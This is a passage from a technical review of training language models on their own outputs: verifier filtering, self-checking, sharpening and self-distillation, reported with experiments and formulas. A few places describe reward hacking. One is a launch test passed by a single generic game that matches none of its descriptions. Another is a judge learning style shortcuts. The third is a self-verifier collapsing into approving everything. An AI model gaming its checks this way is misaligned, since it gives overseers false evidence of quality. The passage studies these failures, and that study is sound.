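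As a control, Zhou and colleagues added 67 copies of reference projects instead of 67 generated ones. The launch rate fell to 5.6%, so the gain did not come simply from training on more projects. In another control, they replaced the launch test with a lenient one that opens the project and quits but lets most errors pass. It accepted 887 of the first model's 888 projects, although only 73 of those could pass the launch test. A model trained on 67 projects that the lenient test had accepted, 54 of them broken, reached a launch rate of 8.6%, about the same as with no generated projects.

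The quality of the generated projects mattered more than their number. The first round reached 13.6% with 67 projects and 11.3% with only 8. When a later round's model generated the 67 projects, the first round reached 22.4%.

The last column of the table, which relies on a model that read each description and the game's code, shows a limitation of the launch test. At the start, more than half of the projects that launched also matched their description. After three rounds, only about a third did. Between rounds 2 and 3, the launch rate rose by 11 percentage points, but the share of projects that also matched rose by only 2. The extra training did produce more good games, but it mainly taught the model to produce games that launch. The launch test cannot detect whether a game matches its description. Zhou and colleagues built a single game with a few moving objects and submitted it for all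 25 descriptions, and it launched every time without matching any of them.

### What wrong answers cost

Zhou and colleagues ran their second set of experiments on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with unit tests. They lightly fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 test problems on the first attempt. The model then wrote eight solutions to each of 1,500 training problems. The researchers built three training sets of 1,300 solutions each and added the same reference solutions to all three.

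Training on solutions that passed every test raised the score to 25.5%. Training on solutions that passed at least half of the tests but not all raised it to 22.5%, so nearly correct programs apparently still help. Training on valid code that failed at least one test left the score at 20.3% and reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%.

To isolate the effect of precision, the researchers then replaced some right solutions with wrong ones, keeping the problems and the number of solutions fixed. They trained 23 models at each level of precision. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

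| Filter precision | Gain in first-attempt score (points) | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

If this relationship held elsewhere, the checker with 70% precision in the earlier example would give about 70% of the benefit of perfect filtering. The 16% case is outside the tested range.

Most of the damage from wrong solutions seems to come from the model learning the wrong code, rather than from having fewer right solutions to train on. Removing a quarter of 944 right solutions and training on the remaining 708 lowered the score by about 0.9 points, which was within the margin of error. Replacing that quarter with wrong solutions lowered it by 2.2 points.

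Rejecting right solutions did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues drew 48 solutions per problem, withheld up to three quarters of the right ones, and selected the same number of solutions from the right ones that remained. This changed the score by 0.03 points. In the same experiment, letting in 25% wrong solutions lowered the score by 1.6 points.

This result depends on having several correct solutions to each problem. If a checker rejects the only correct solution to a hard problem, the student has none to train on for that problem. A real checker may also consistently reject an unusual type of correct answer, which an experiment that hides a fraction of each problem's correct solutions may not capture. Zhou and colleagues mention an exception, a study by Gureja and colleagues in which models wrote the tests. Some of the code that failed those tests was valuable,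 and relaxing the requirement to pass all of them recovered it.

More sampling produced a clear gain only when the filter was strict. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem raised the score by 1.6 points when solutions had to pass every test. With the set of partly working solutions, the gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Strict filtering also scored higher with 8 samples per problem than loose filtering did with 32.

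In RLVR, rejecting right answers seems to do more harm than accepting wrong ones, the reverse of filtering, because training makes a rejected answer less likely instead of just leaving it unused. Zhou and colleagues ran RLVR with a checker that rejected a quarter of the right answers, and again with one that accepted a quarter of the wrong answers. Measured by an accurate check, 69.6% of the model's training answers were right when the checker made no errors, 62.9% when it accepted some wrong answers and 60.8% when it rejected some right ones. The difference on separate test problems was in the same direction but within the margin of error. These runs used only 50 problems, chosen because the model solved each of them between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

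This analysis counts a program as correct if it passes the tests. A program can pass every test and still contain a bug, so the strict filter's precision is 100% only by definition. The final scores were based on the same tests, so they would not reflect any bug that the tests consistently miss.

### When an imperfect checker is enough

A theoretical result suggests that a checker needs to reach a certain threshold. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyze a task with two possible labels. The generator labels a share p of the examples wrongly. The checker keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, and the student trains on an unlimited number of the labels it keeps. They prove that the outcome depends on whether p is below or above

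p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The student learns to label everything correctly if the generator's error rate is below p*, and gets everything wrong if it is above. At p*, exactly half of the accepted labels are right. For the checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, p* is about 90.5%, so that checker would be good enough for a generator that is right 20% of the time but not for one that is right 2% of the time.

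This sharp switch depends on having only two labels, so that every wrong label pushes the model in the same direction. Incorrect programs fail in many different ways and often contain useful parts, which probably explains why the APPS models still improved when only a quarter of the accepted solutions were correct. The reference solutions in their training data may also have helped.

Feng and colleagues' experiment with a more complex task also shows a gradual change. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. It came within 1% of the correct result about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than this generator. When an exact checker filtered the answers, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. The researchers also tested checkers that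 accepted every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model began to beat the generator when p* reached about 0.65, which by the formula corresponds to accepting roughly half of the wrong answers. At that point, well over half of the accepted answers must have been wrong.

For open-ended tasks, it can be hard to tell in advance which checker will work, and a model that is good at a task may not be good at selecting another model's attempts. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, an open Meta model, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with the human versions beat one trained on the entire human collection. This filter used all the human summaries, so it added a lot of outside information. Keeping the summaries to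 which a fine-tuned Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Selecting by Llama-2's own probabilities worked better.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Over many rounds, the verifier's errors can come to matter more than the generator's. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves, for linear regression, that a model repeatedly retrained on filtered data ends up at the verifier's own estimate of the parameters. The verifier in that proof accepts data points close enough to the predictions it makes from this estimate.

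A simplified version with one unknown number shows how this works. Suppose the model's estimate is 0 and the verifier's is 1. The model generates a large number of values, scattered around its own estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts those within 1 of its own estimate, which means values between 0 and 2. The average accepted value is 0.72, which becomes the model's next estimate. The next two rounds bring the estimate to 0.92 and 0.98.

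If the true value is 0.7, the first round removes nearly all of the model's error, but later rounds raise it again to almost 0.3. If the true value is 0.4, the first round helps slightly, but the model ends up further from the truth than it started. If the verifier's estimate is exactly right, every round helps. In the paper's analysis, a stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but to the same value.

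The paper's experiments fit this pattern. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, keeping the tenth that a second network rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits. The second network had trained on those same 60,000 digits, so the filter passed on information from far more real data than the generator had seen. When the second network had trained on less real data, the images stopped improving early or got worse.

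Even a perfectly accurate checker can leave a model with little to learn. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression model that generates each answer by adding random noise to its own prediction. The checker compares each answer with the true value and accepts it if the difference is within a set tolerance. When the noise is small, answers pass mainly where the model's prediction was already accurate, so the model learns little from them. When the noise is larger than the model's typical error, many answers pass because the noise canceled that error, and training on them corrects the model.

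If the noise also exceeds the tolerance and the student updates all its parameters, its remaining error is on the order of

(d/n)(δ/σ)⁴ + dδσ/m,

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of real examples the generator learned from and m the number of generated answers. The first term is what remains of the generator's error. Making the tolerance half as large as the noise reduces it to roughly a sixteenth. The second term comes from the limited number of generated answers, and it grows with the noise. A moderate amount of noise is therefore best. Sheen and Zhou compare it to sampling temperature, which suggests that generating training data at a very low temperature can waste a good checker.

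A stricter tolerance can also backfire when fine-tuning updates only some of a model's parameters, as many methods do to save memory. The fixed parameters keep their errors, which interfere with learning the rest when few answers pass. Sheen and Zhou trained simple models to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are, and found the best results at intermediate levels of both noise and strictness. The human ratings they used as the truth are themselves noisy, so the effect the theory describes may not be the only cause.

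### How much a yes or no teaches

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, while a worked solution can run to hundreds of words. Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that verdicts are the more efficient way to teach. Let Q be the question, Y the model's answer, S the training signal and [Y] the class that the answer belongs to, such as right or wrong. They split the information in the signal into two parts:

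I(Y;S|Q) = I([Y];S|Q) + I(Y;S|[Y],Q).

The first part is task-relevant and concerns whether the answer is right. The second, within-class information, distinguishes between equally good answers. Li and colleagues define efficiency as the first part divided by the total, so a verdict that depends only on whether the answer is right has an efficiency of 100%. A demonstration also specifies a particular method and wording. If M answers are equally good, picking out one of them takes log₂ M bits that the task doesn't require.

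The decomposition is correct, but it measures the share of information that is about which answers are right, not the amount. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 16,000 possible answers, divided into 16 groups of 1,000, and the answers in exactly one group are right. A demonstration, which is one right answer, carries about 14 bits. Of these, 4 identify the right group and 10 only distinguish between its members, so the demonstration's efficiency is 29%. A verdict on whether a random guess is right has an efficiency of 100% but carries 0.34 bits. The demonstration therefore provides about twelve times as much information about which answers are right.

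Li and colleagues get the opposite result because they treat a demonstration as a test of whether the model's output exactly matches the reference answer. The output almost never matches, so the test provides very little information. But a model trained on a demonstration receives the whole answer and doesn't have to produce it first.

Verdicts can still be better in practice for other reasons. They are often easy to produce, so a model can receive thousands of them. They may also be easier to learn from, because the student doesn't have to absorb irrelevant details. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested this second idea by training an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. Training could adjust only a handful of numbers, which controlled small changes throughout the network.

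| Training | 13 adjustable numbers | 120 adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from verdicts | 91% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 83% | 84% |

The untrained model scored 76%. The update consisted of thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run used about 90,000 verdicts, each worth at most one bit. Very little information was enough to produce a large gain, and the model learned much more efficiently from verdicts than from solutions. According to Morris and colleagues, fine-tuning on solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

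This is good evidence that verdicts are easier to use when a model can change very little, but not that they contain more information or are better for teaching something new. A skill like arithmetic cannot fit in 208 bits, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights. The model may also have improved partly by presenting its answers differently. In another setup that Morris and colleagues report, the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before training and only 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The gains were larger on harder math tests, and the average over six tests, including this one, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%.

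The comparison also changed both the training method and the source of the solutions. Fine-tuning used worked solutions from a dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues note that fine-tuning on model outputs might behave differently. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on full solutions that the model wrote itself, so their style and wording are already probable for it. Relative to the generator's own distribution, perfect filtering at a 20% success rate adds only the 2.3 bits per answer calculated earlier. The model may therefore have much less to learn about someone else's way of writing.

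Even at 100% efficiency, a verdict also doesn't show why an answer passed. Li and colleagues had this problem when training a model to judge solutions in math, code and logic. By accident, all their correct examples came from one family of models, which wrote long answers, and all the incorrect ones came from another, which wrote short answers. The judge learned to recognize length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on balanced examples leveled off, and its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. Accuracy started improving again once they rebalanced the data.

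## When the generator checks its own work

A developer who has no tests or reference answers can still filter generated data by having the generator grade its own answers. This adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the model computes its verdicts from the same weights as its answers, so the data processing inequality still applies.

Self-checking can still change which answer the model gives first. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) that when a model trains on unselected samples drawn exactly from its own probabilities, the expected update is zero. Selecting among the samples gives the training a direction, but it leads toward right answers only if the model accepts them more often than wrong ones.

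### Why judging can be easier than writing

For many problems, such as factoring a large number, checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It is easy to calculate the probability a model gives to a complete answer, but finding the model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every model.

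Suppose a model starts its answer with one word 60% of the time and another word 40% of the time. The first word has three equally likely continuations, and the second has only one. Taking the most probable word at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 20%, although another answer has a probability of 40%.

For facts, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare checking to recognition in human memory, where picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. A model judging a fact usually chooses between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while recalling the fact takes a series of choices from the whole vocabulary, any of which can go wrong. They also mention matters of taste, where a model can prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it, though it is hard to measure objectively which text is better.

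A model can still miss its own mistakes, because it is judging answers that were plausible enough for it to generate. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3-8B accepted its own flawed math solutions. One solution assumed that a sequence converges to the average of its first 2,020 terms. A verifier with extra training rejected this solution and identified the error.

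### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgement is worth. Let J(f) be the average score of a generator f on some task, and let û_g(x,y) be the rating that a verifier g gives to answer y on question x. A function w turns ratings into weights, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution,

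f[w(û_g)](y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(û_g(x,y)),

which has the same form as the filtered distribution in the previous section. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(f,g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

For self-checking, f and g are the same model. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the most that was possible there, then averages over questions:

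gap_rel(f,g) = E_x[ (J_x(f[w(û_g)]) − J_x(f)) / (U_max − J_x(f)) ].

Here J_x is the expected score on question x and U_max is the highest possible score. The relative version is useful for comparing models, because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

The table shows four different answers a model gives to a made-up question. Only A is right, but the model gives B most often. The second column shows how often the model accepts each answer when asked to check it.

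| Answer | Model's probability | Accepted by self-check | After filtering once | After filtering three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 80% | 59% | 92% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 29% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 2% | below 1% |

The gap is about 29 points, and the relative gap is about 41%. If a student learns the filtered distribution exactly, A becomes its most likely answer after one round. The preference for A was already in the weights, but sampling alone did not reveal it. If the self-check had accepted B 80% of the time and A 30%, the same procedure would have lowered the probability of the right answer to 20% in the first round and toward zero in later rounds.

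When answers are simply right or wrong, the gap on a question depends on three numbers. If the model is right with probability r and accepts a share a of its right answers and b of its wrong ones, the gap works out as

r(1 − r)(a − b) / (ar + b(1 − r)).

It is positive only if a is greater than b, and it shrinks to zero as r approaches 0 or 1. Self-checking therefore helps little on questions that the model almost never or almost always gets right.

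Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and rated each answer once. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The researchers compared several ways of rating, including using the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and having the model write out its reasoning, then give a score from 1 to 10.

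With the written scores, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the main training run. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows with the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase within a model family would add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When a different model served as the verifier, the gap was consistently larger for stronger verifiers and smaller for stronger generators.

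With nearly every rating method, the smallest models, including the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Most models also failed to improve themselves on information retrieval and on reasoning problems beyond their abilities.

Repeating the process helps only briefly. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, at a rate that did not depend on model size, while the model's answers became less varied. One would expect this if each round removes the mistakes the model can recognize and leaves the ones it accepts. *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the process with equations in which solving and verifying ability each approach a limit exponentially. The limit for solving is higher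 if verification starts with a larger lead.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues treat self-improvement as a way to save computation. A model could give better answers if it wrote many, rated them and returned the best. Training can instead teach it to give such an answer immediately. They call this sharpening, and define a sharpened model as one that approximately returns the answer with the highest self-reward:

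π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y|x).

The self-reward r_self is any rating that comes from the original model alone, such as its confidence or its own evaluation of the answer. Huang and colleagues use the simplest one for their theory, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

They study two families of algorithms. SFT-Sharpening draws N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. RLHF-Sharpening uses reinforcement learning to raise the self-reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π_base. Its ideal result is

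π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r_self(y|x)/β).

When the self-reward is the logarithm of the probability, this raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to add up to 1. In the made-up example above, β = 1 squares the probabilities, which raises the wrong answer B from 40% to 53% and leaves A at 30%. With β = 0.1, B rises to about 96%. The choice of self-reward can decide whether sharpening helps, since the model's verdicts favored A while its probabilities favored B.

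On real problems, probability was a useful guide fairly often. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 complete answers often worked better than taking the most probable token at each step. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, right answers were noticeably more probable than wrong ones. For some combinations of model and task, they also fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, which improved its first answers.

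As with an outside check, sampling can only find a highly rated answer if the model produces it often enough, a condition that Huang and colleagues call coverage. If the best-rated answer has probability p, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Huang and colleagues formally measure how much work an algorithm does by counting the questions, samples and probability calculations it uses. They prove lower limits on these numbers that depend on coverage. When coverage is sufficient, SFT-Sharpening is optimal in the worst case, meaning that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of sampling can do fundamentally better. A variant that adjusts the number of answers it draws as it runs can get below the limit. A version of RLHF-Sharpening designed to explore unusual answers can work without coverage.

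These guarantees are about reaching the answers the model rates highest. Only experiments can show whether those answers are right.

### Training on self-checked answers

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a strict form of self-checking on Qwen3 models that had already gone through extensive training in reasoning. They took tens of thousands of math, science and coding questions from an existing collection and discarded the answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question, and a solution had to pass all of these checks:

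- The model reads only the solution, infers what the question was, and compares this with the real question.
- It looks for errors of fact and logic.
- It judges whether the final answer is correct.

The model ran every check five times and rejected a solution if any verdict was negative. It then trained on the solutions that passed. The table shows the average gain in first-attempt accuracy over two test sets per subject, in percentage points.

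| Model | Math | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Filtering clearly mattered in coding, where training the 4-billion-parameter model on unfiltered solutions made it worse. When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with a simple question about whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, the math gain fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Generating more solutions helped most when the checks were strict, because strict checks left too little to train on when there were few solutions.

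Training also seems to have given the models much of the benefit of checking. Lee and Liang ran the original models with the same procedure at test time, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained models, with one call per problem, did better in five of six comparisons.

The math results come from two contests with about 30 problems each, so a 10-point gain on either contest is about three problems, though repeated attempts at one or the other reduce sampling noise. Eight solutions with five repetitions was also the best combination the researchers tried on these same contests, which may slightly inflate the 4B math result. The 16.7-point math gain in the paper's abstract is the sum of the gains on the two contests.

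### How close self-checking comes to true labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-checking with true labels on puzzles that have one verifiable solution. In Knights and Knaves, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

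In the basic version, the model judged each answer several times. The researchers set a threshold for how many verdicts had to agree, discarded unclear cases and trained the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. In the revision version, the model used its own feedback to rewrite its answers, and the researchers trained it on cases where it rejected one attempt and accepted the next. In the version with true labels, the researchers used known solutions to sort right answers from wrong ones.

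| Model | Before training | Self-check | Self-check with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The self-check column shows the best of four thresholds. For the 1B model, the other three thresholds lowered accuracy. Small models also often spoiled correct solutions when they tried to revise them.

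Revision gave the 12B model 87% of the gain from true labels, but the comparison somewhat favors revision. With revision, the model could supply corrected solutions to puzzles it had first got wrong, while the true labels only sorted its original attempts. True labels combined with revision might well have done better than 53.6%.

More rounds of self-checking added little. A second round raised the 4B model's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3%. The third round was tried at four thresholds, and the best reached 44.1%. The other three did not beat 43.3%, so the last gain may be noise. When the second round used true labels instead, accuracy reached 53.2%.

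The pattern was similar when training moved on to harder puzzles. The 4B model reached 44.8% when it checked its own work on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. It reached 53.3% when true labels replaced self-checking in the second stage only, the same as with true labels in both stages. In this experiment, self-checking could replace true labels on the easy puzzles but not on the harder ones.

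Qi and colleagues also report that self-checking improved first attempts but left pass@32 largely unchanged, as we would expect from sharpening. The model became more likely to give solutions it could already find, but there is little sign that it learned to solve puzzles it previously could not.

Gains were smaller on ordinary reasoning problems. After training on 20,000 problems, some without automatically checkable answers, the 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of MATH problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems about tables. On GSM8K it fell from 89.2% to 89.0%. Lee and Liang reported larger gains with questions from a closely related collection. Their stricter checks may partly explain this, but they also used different models, training methods and tests.

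### Recognizing facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues traced how the gap develops for individual facts. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They then fine-tuned models from four families, at two sizes each, on these sentences. During training, they tested whether the models could state each fact, accept it when offered and reject a false alternative.

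The models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it. At some points in training, recognition was well above chance while recall was close to zero. With more training, the gap usually closed as both abilities approached their maximum, though it persisted throughout in one small model. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

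GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern when tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, the models could neither state nor recognize the facts. As coverage increased, they first became able to recognize the facts and then to recall them. They never fully reached the recall stage for any year of lottery numbers, which people write about least.

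These results may seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that most models can't improve themselves on information retrieval. This is probably because recognition helps little when the right answer rarely appears among the samples, since even a fairly good check then accepts mostly wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues also mostly gave the models ready-made candidates, while a self-check has to reject the model's own mistakes, which may be harder. However, the gap does sometimes appear for facts. The models that Gekhman and colleagues studied ranked their own candidate answers better when asked whether each was true.

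Davidson and colleagues also changed facts by rewriting the training sentences to give new answers. The models then generated the new answers and almost never the old ones, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. This might do little harm when a model filters its own answers, because it rarely generates the outdated ones. It could matter more if the model filtered documents or another model's outputs.

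### Whether self-checking can prevent collapse

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering by internal confidence can prevent collapse even when all the training data is synthetic. It also shows that without such a filter, errors grow exponentially from round to round unless there is enough real data.

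The result appears to assume that the confidence scores come from a fixed model. In the setting Sumit and colleagues describe, the base model acts as the verifier and scores several candidate answers to each prompt. Because it stays the same while the generator changes, its judgement cannot get worse as the loop continues. Its confidence also has to be a good guide to the quality of an answer.

This fits the information bound. Call the base model Z₀ and the model after t rounds Z_t. If Z_t has lost some of the information in Z₀, then I(X;Z₀|Z_t) is positive, and the base model's scores are an outside signal for the later model. A fixed self-verifier can therefore help the loop keep the information it started with. But no later model can contain more information about the truth than Z₀ did, because everything in the loop derives from Z₀.

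A verifier that changes along with the generator offers much less protection. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning in which a model judges its own answers, describes a failure called always-yes collapse. When the generator and the verifier share weights, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Without a countermeasure, the judge can come to approve almost everything. Low-quality answers then earn high rewards, and training stops improving the generator's answers.

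Sumit and colleagues tested a simple confidence filter without a fixed verifier. Over five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on the half of its answers in which it was most confident. They then measured its confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions, correcting for its initial overconfidence. Its average confidence was 4.6 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below after training on a random half of the answers. Accuracy was about 56% in both cases, so the filter raised the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

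The test of the confidence filter was a single run that measured overconfidence rather than collapse. Fu and colleagues' filter compares several answers to the same question, but this one compared answers to different questions, so it probably favored questions the model already found easy.

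## Gains from training on unchecked outputs

Training a model on its own unselected answers should change nothing on average if those answers follow the model's own probabilities. But developers can alter the probabilities when they generate the data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with a 30-billion-parameter model in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. The model solved 42.4% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt before training and 55.3% afterwards, although nobody had checked any of the training data.

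### Apple's simple self-distillation

Researchers at Apple had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems, then fine-tuned the same model on those solutions. Distillation usually trains a student model to imitate a separate teacher, but here one model was both. The researchers never ran the programs, and they removed only empty answers and single-line stubs.

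Six models were tested on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and on v5, which has 374 older problems. The "thinking" models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | v6, first attempt | v6, within five attempts | v5, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% | 12.7% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% | 34.3% → 45.7% |
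| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% | 45.8% → 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% | 59.6% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% | 69.1% → 69.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% | 67.6% → 70.7% |

Some of these gains are small, such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking's 2.1 points on v6, which is fewer than three problems. The two Qwen instruct models gained much more, and more still when allowed five attempts per problem. On the hardest v6 problems, the share Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. A model that had only learned to repeat its most common answer would have gained little from the extra attempts.

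Better sampling settings alone did not produce the same gain. When the researchers varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its first-attempt score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points. For the other three Qwen models, the trained version beat the original's best setting by 1.1 to 5.8 points.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a small probability. At a fork, several tokens are reasonable, such as the first words of different algorithms. Raising the sampling temperature adds variety at forks but also causes errors at locks, while lowering it reduces those errors but makes the model use the same algorithm every time.

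To generate the training data, they sampled Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 1.6, which flattens its token probabilities. They kept only the 20 most probable tokens, then narrowed these to the smallest group of top tokens holding at least 80% of the probability. The table applies this rule to two made-up positions.

| Position | Original probabilities | Probabilities in the training data |
|---|---|---|
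| Lock | 99% right, ten wrong tokens at 0.1% each | 100% right |
| Fork | 50%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 23%, 20%, 15%, 0% |

The same rule removes every error at the lock and makes the fork more varied. Small errors at locks add up over a program. With a 1% chance of a wrong token at each of 100 locks, only 37% of programs would have no errors at the locks.

However, sampling the original model with these settings would give the same probabilities without any training. Training helps because developers can then apply a second temperature and cutoff to the trained model, and the paper shows that no single setting can match the effect of both steps in every context. In a small artificial task where the researchers could calculate everything exactly, the two steps together raised the best achievable success rate from 8.3% to 13.8%. A sampling program that applied both steps in a row to the original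 model might do as well, but the temperature sweep doesn't test that.

Another experiment suggests that the gains also have another cause. The researchers generated training data at a temperature of 2.0 with no cutoff. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 48.1% on the first attempt and 64.0% within five. These are the best results among 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model's first-attempt score.

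This result clearly does not depend on learning from correct programs, and it is hard to explain by the two-step argument because there was no first cutoff. At its best test temperature, 0.9, a student that fitted this data perfectly would behave exactly like the original model at 1.8 with the same test-time cutoffs. The gain therefore probably depends on the student fitting the data imperfectly, perhaps by learning patterns that many samples share and ignoring much of the noise.

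### What the experimenters supplied

The method uses no verifier, but people chose the problems, the temperatures, the cutoffs and the length of training. The problems direct the training toward competitive programming. The settings carry very little information, since picking the best of 100 combinations by test score reveals at most log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits about the test. That is far too little to teach a model to program, but it can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

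The researchers tuned their settings on LiveCodeBench v6, which may have inflated the v6 results. The average gain across the six models was 5.8 points on v6 and 4.7 on v5, so any inflation seems modest.

The gains did not always extend to other tasks. The two 30-billion-parameter models changed by about two points or less on tests of mathematics, general programming and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on a 2024 math contest and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the math contest, because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number.

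### Other attempts, and repeated rounds

Other researchers have had less success with unfiltered data. Lee and Liang, for example, found that training on it made Qwen3-4B worse at coding. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.1 and 1.6 for their 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. A temperature below 1 reduces variety at points where the model could reasonably continue in several ways, which may explain the difference in results, though the two teams also used different versions of the model.

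*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included simple self-distillation as a baseline for Qwen2.5-7B. The average over six tests fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.3%. The two coding scores rose by 1.6 and 0.6 points, but accuracy in using software tools fell from 61.8% to 55.9%. During testing, the model always output its most probable token, so unlikely wrong tokens could not cause errors even before training. This is a weak test of the proposed mechanism, but it shows that the benefit depends on how people use the trained model.

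Zhang and colleagues trained for a single round. In the made-up fork, if every student fitted its data exactly, a second round under the same rule would remove the fourth token. Each later round would push the remaining three closer to equal probabilities. The model would lose both its rare options and its knowledge of which common option is best. Real students fit less exactly, so this only illustrates the kind of damage a closed loop can do.

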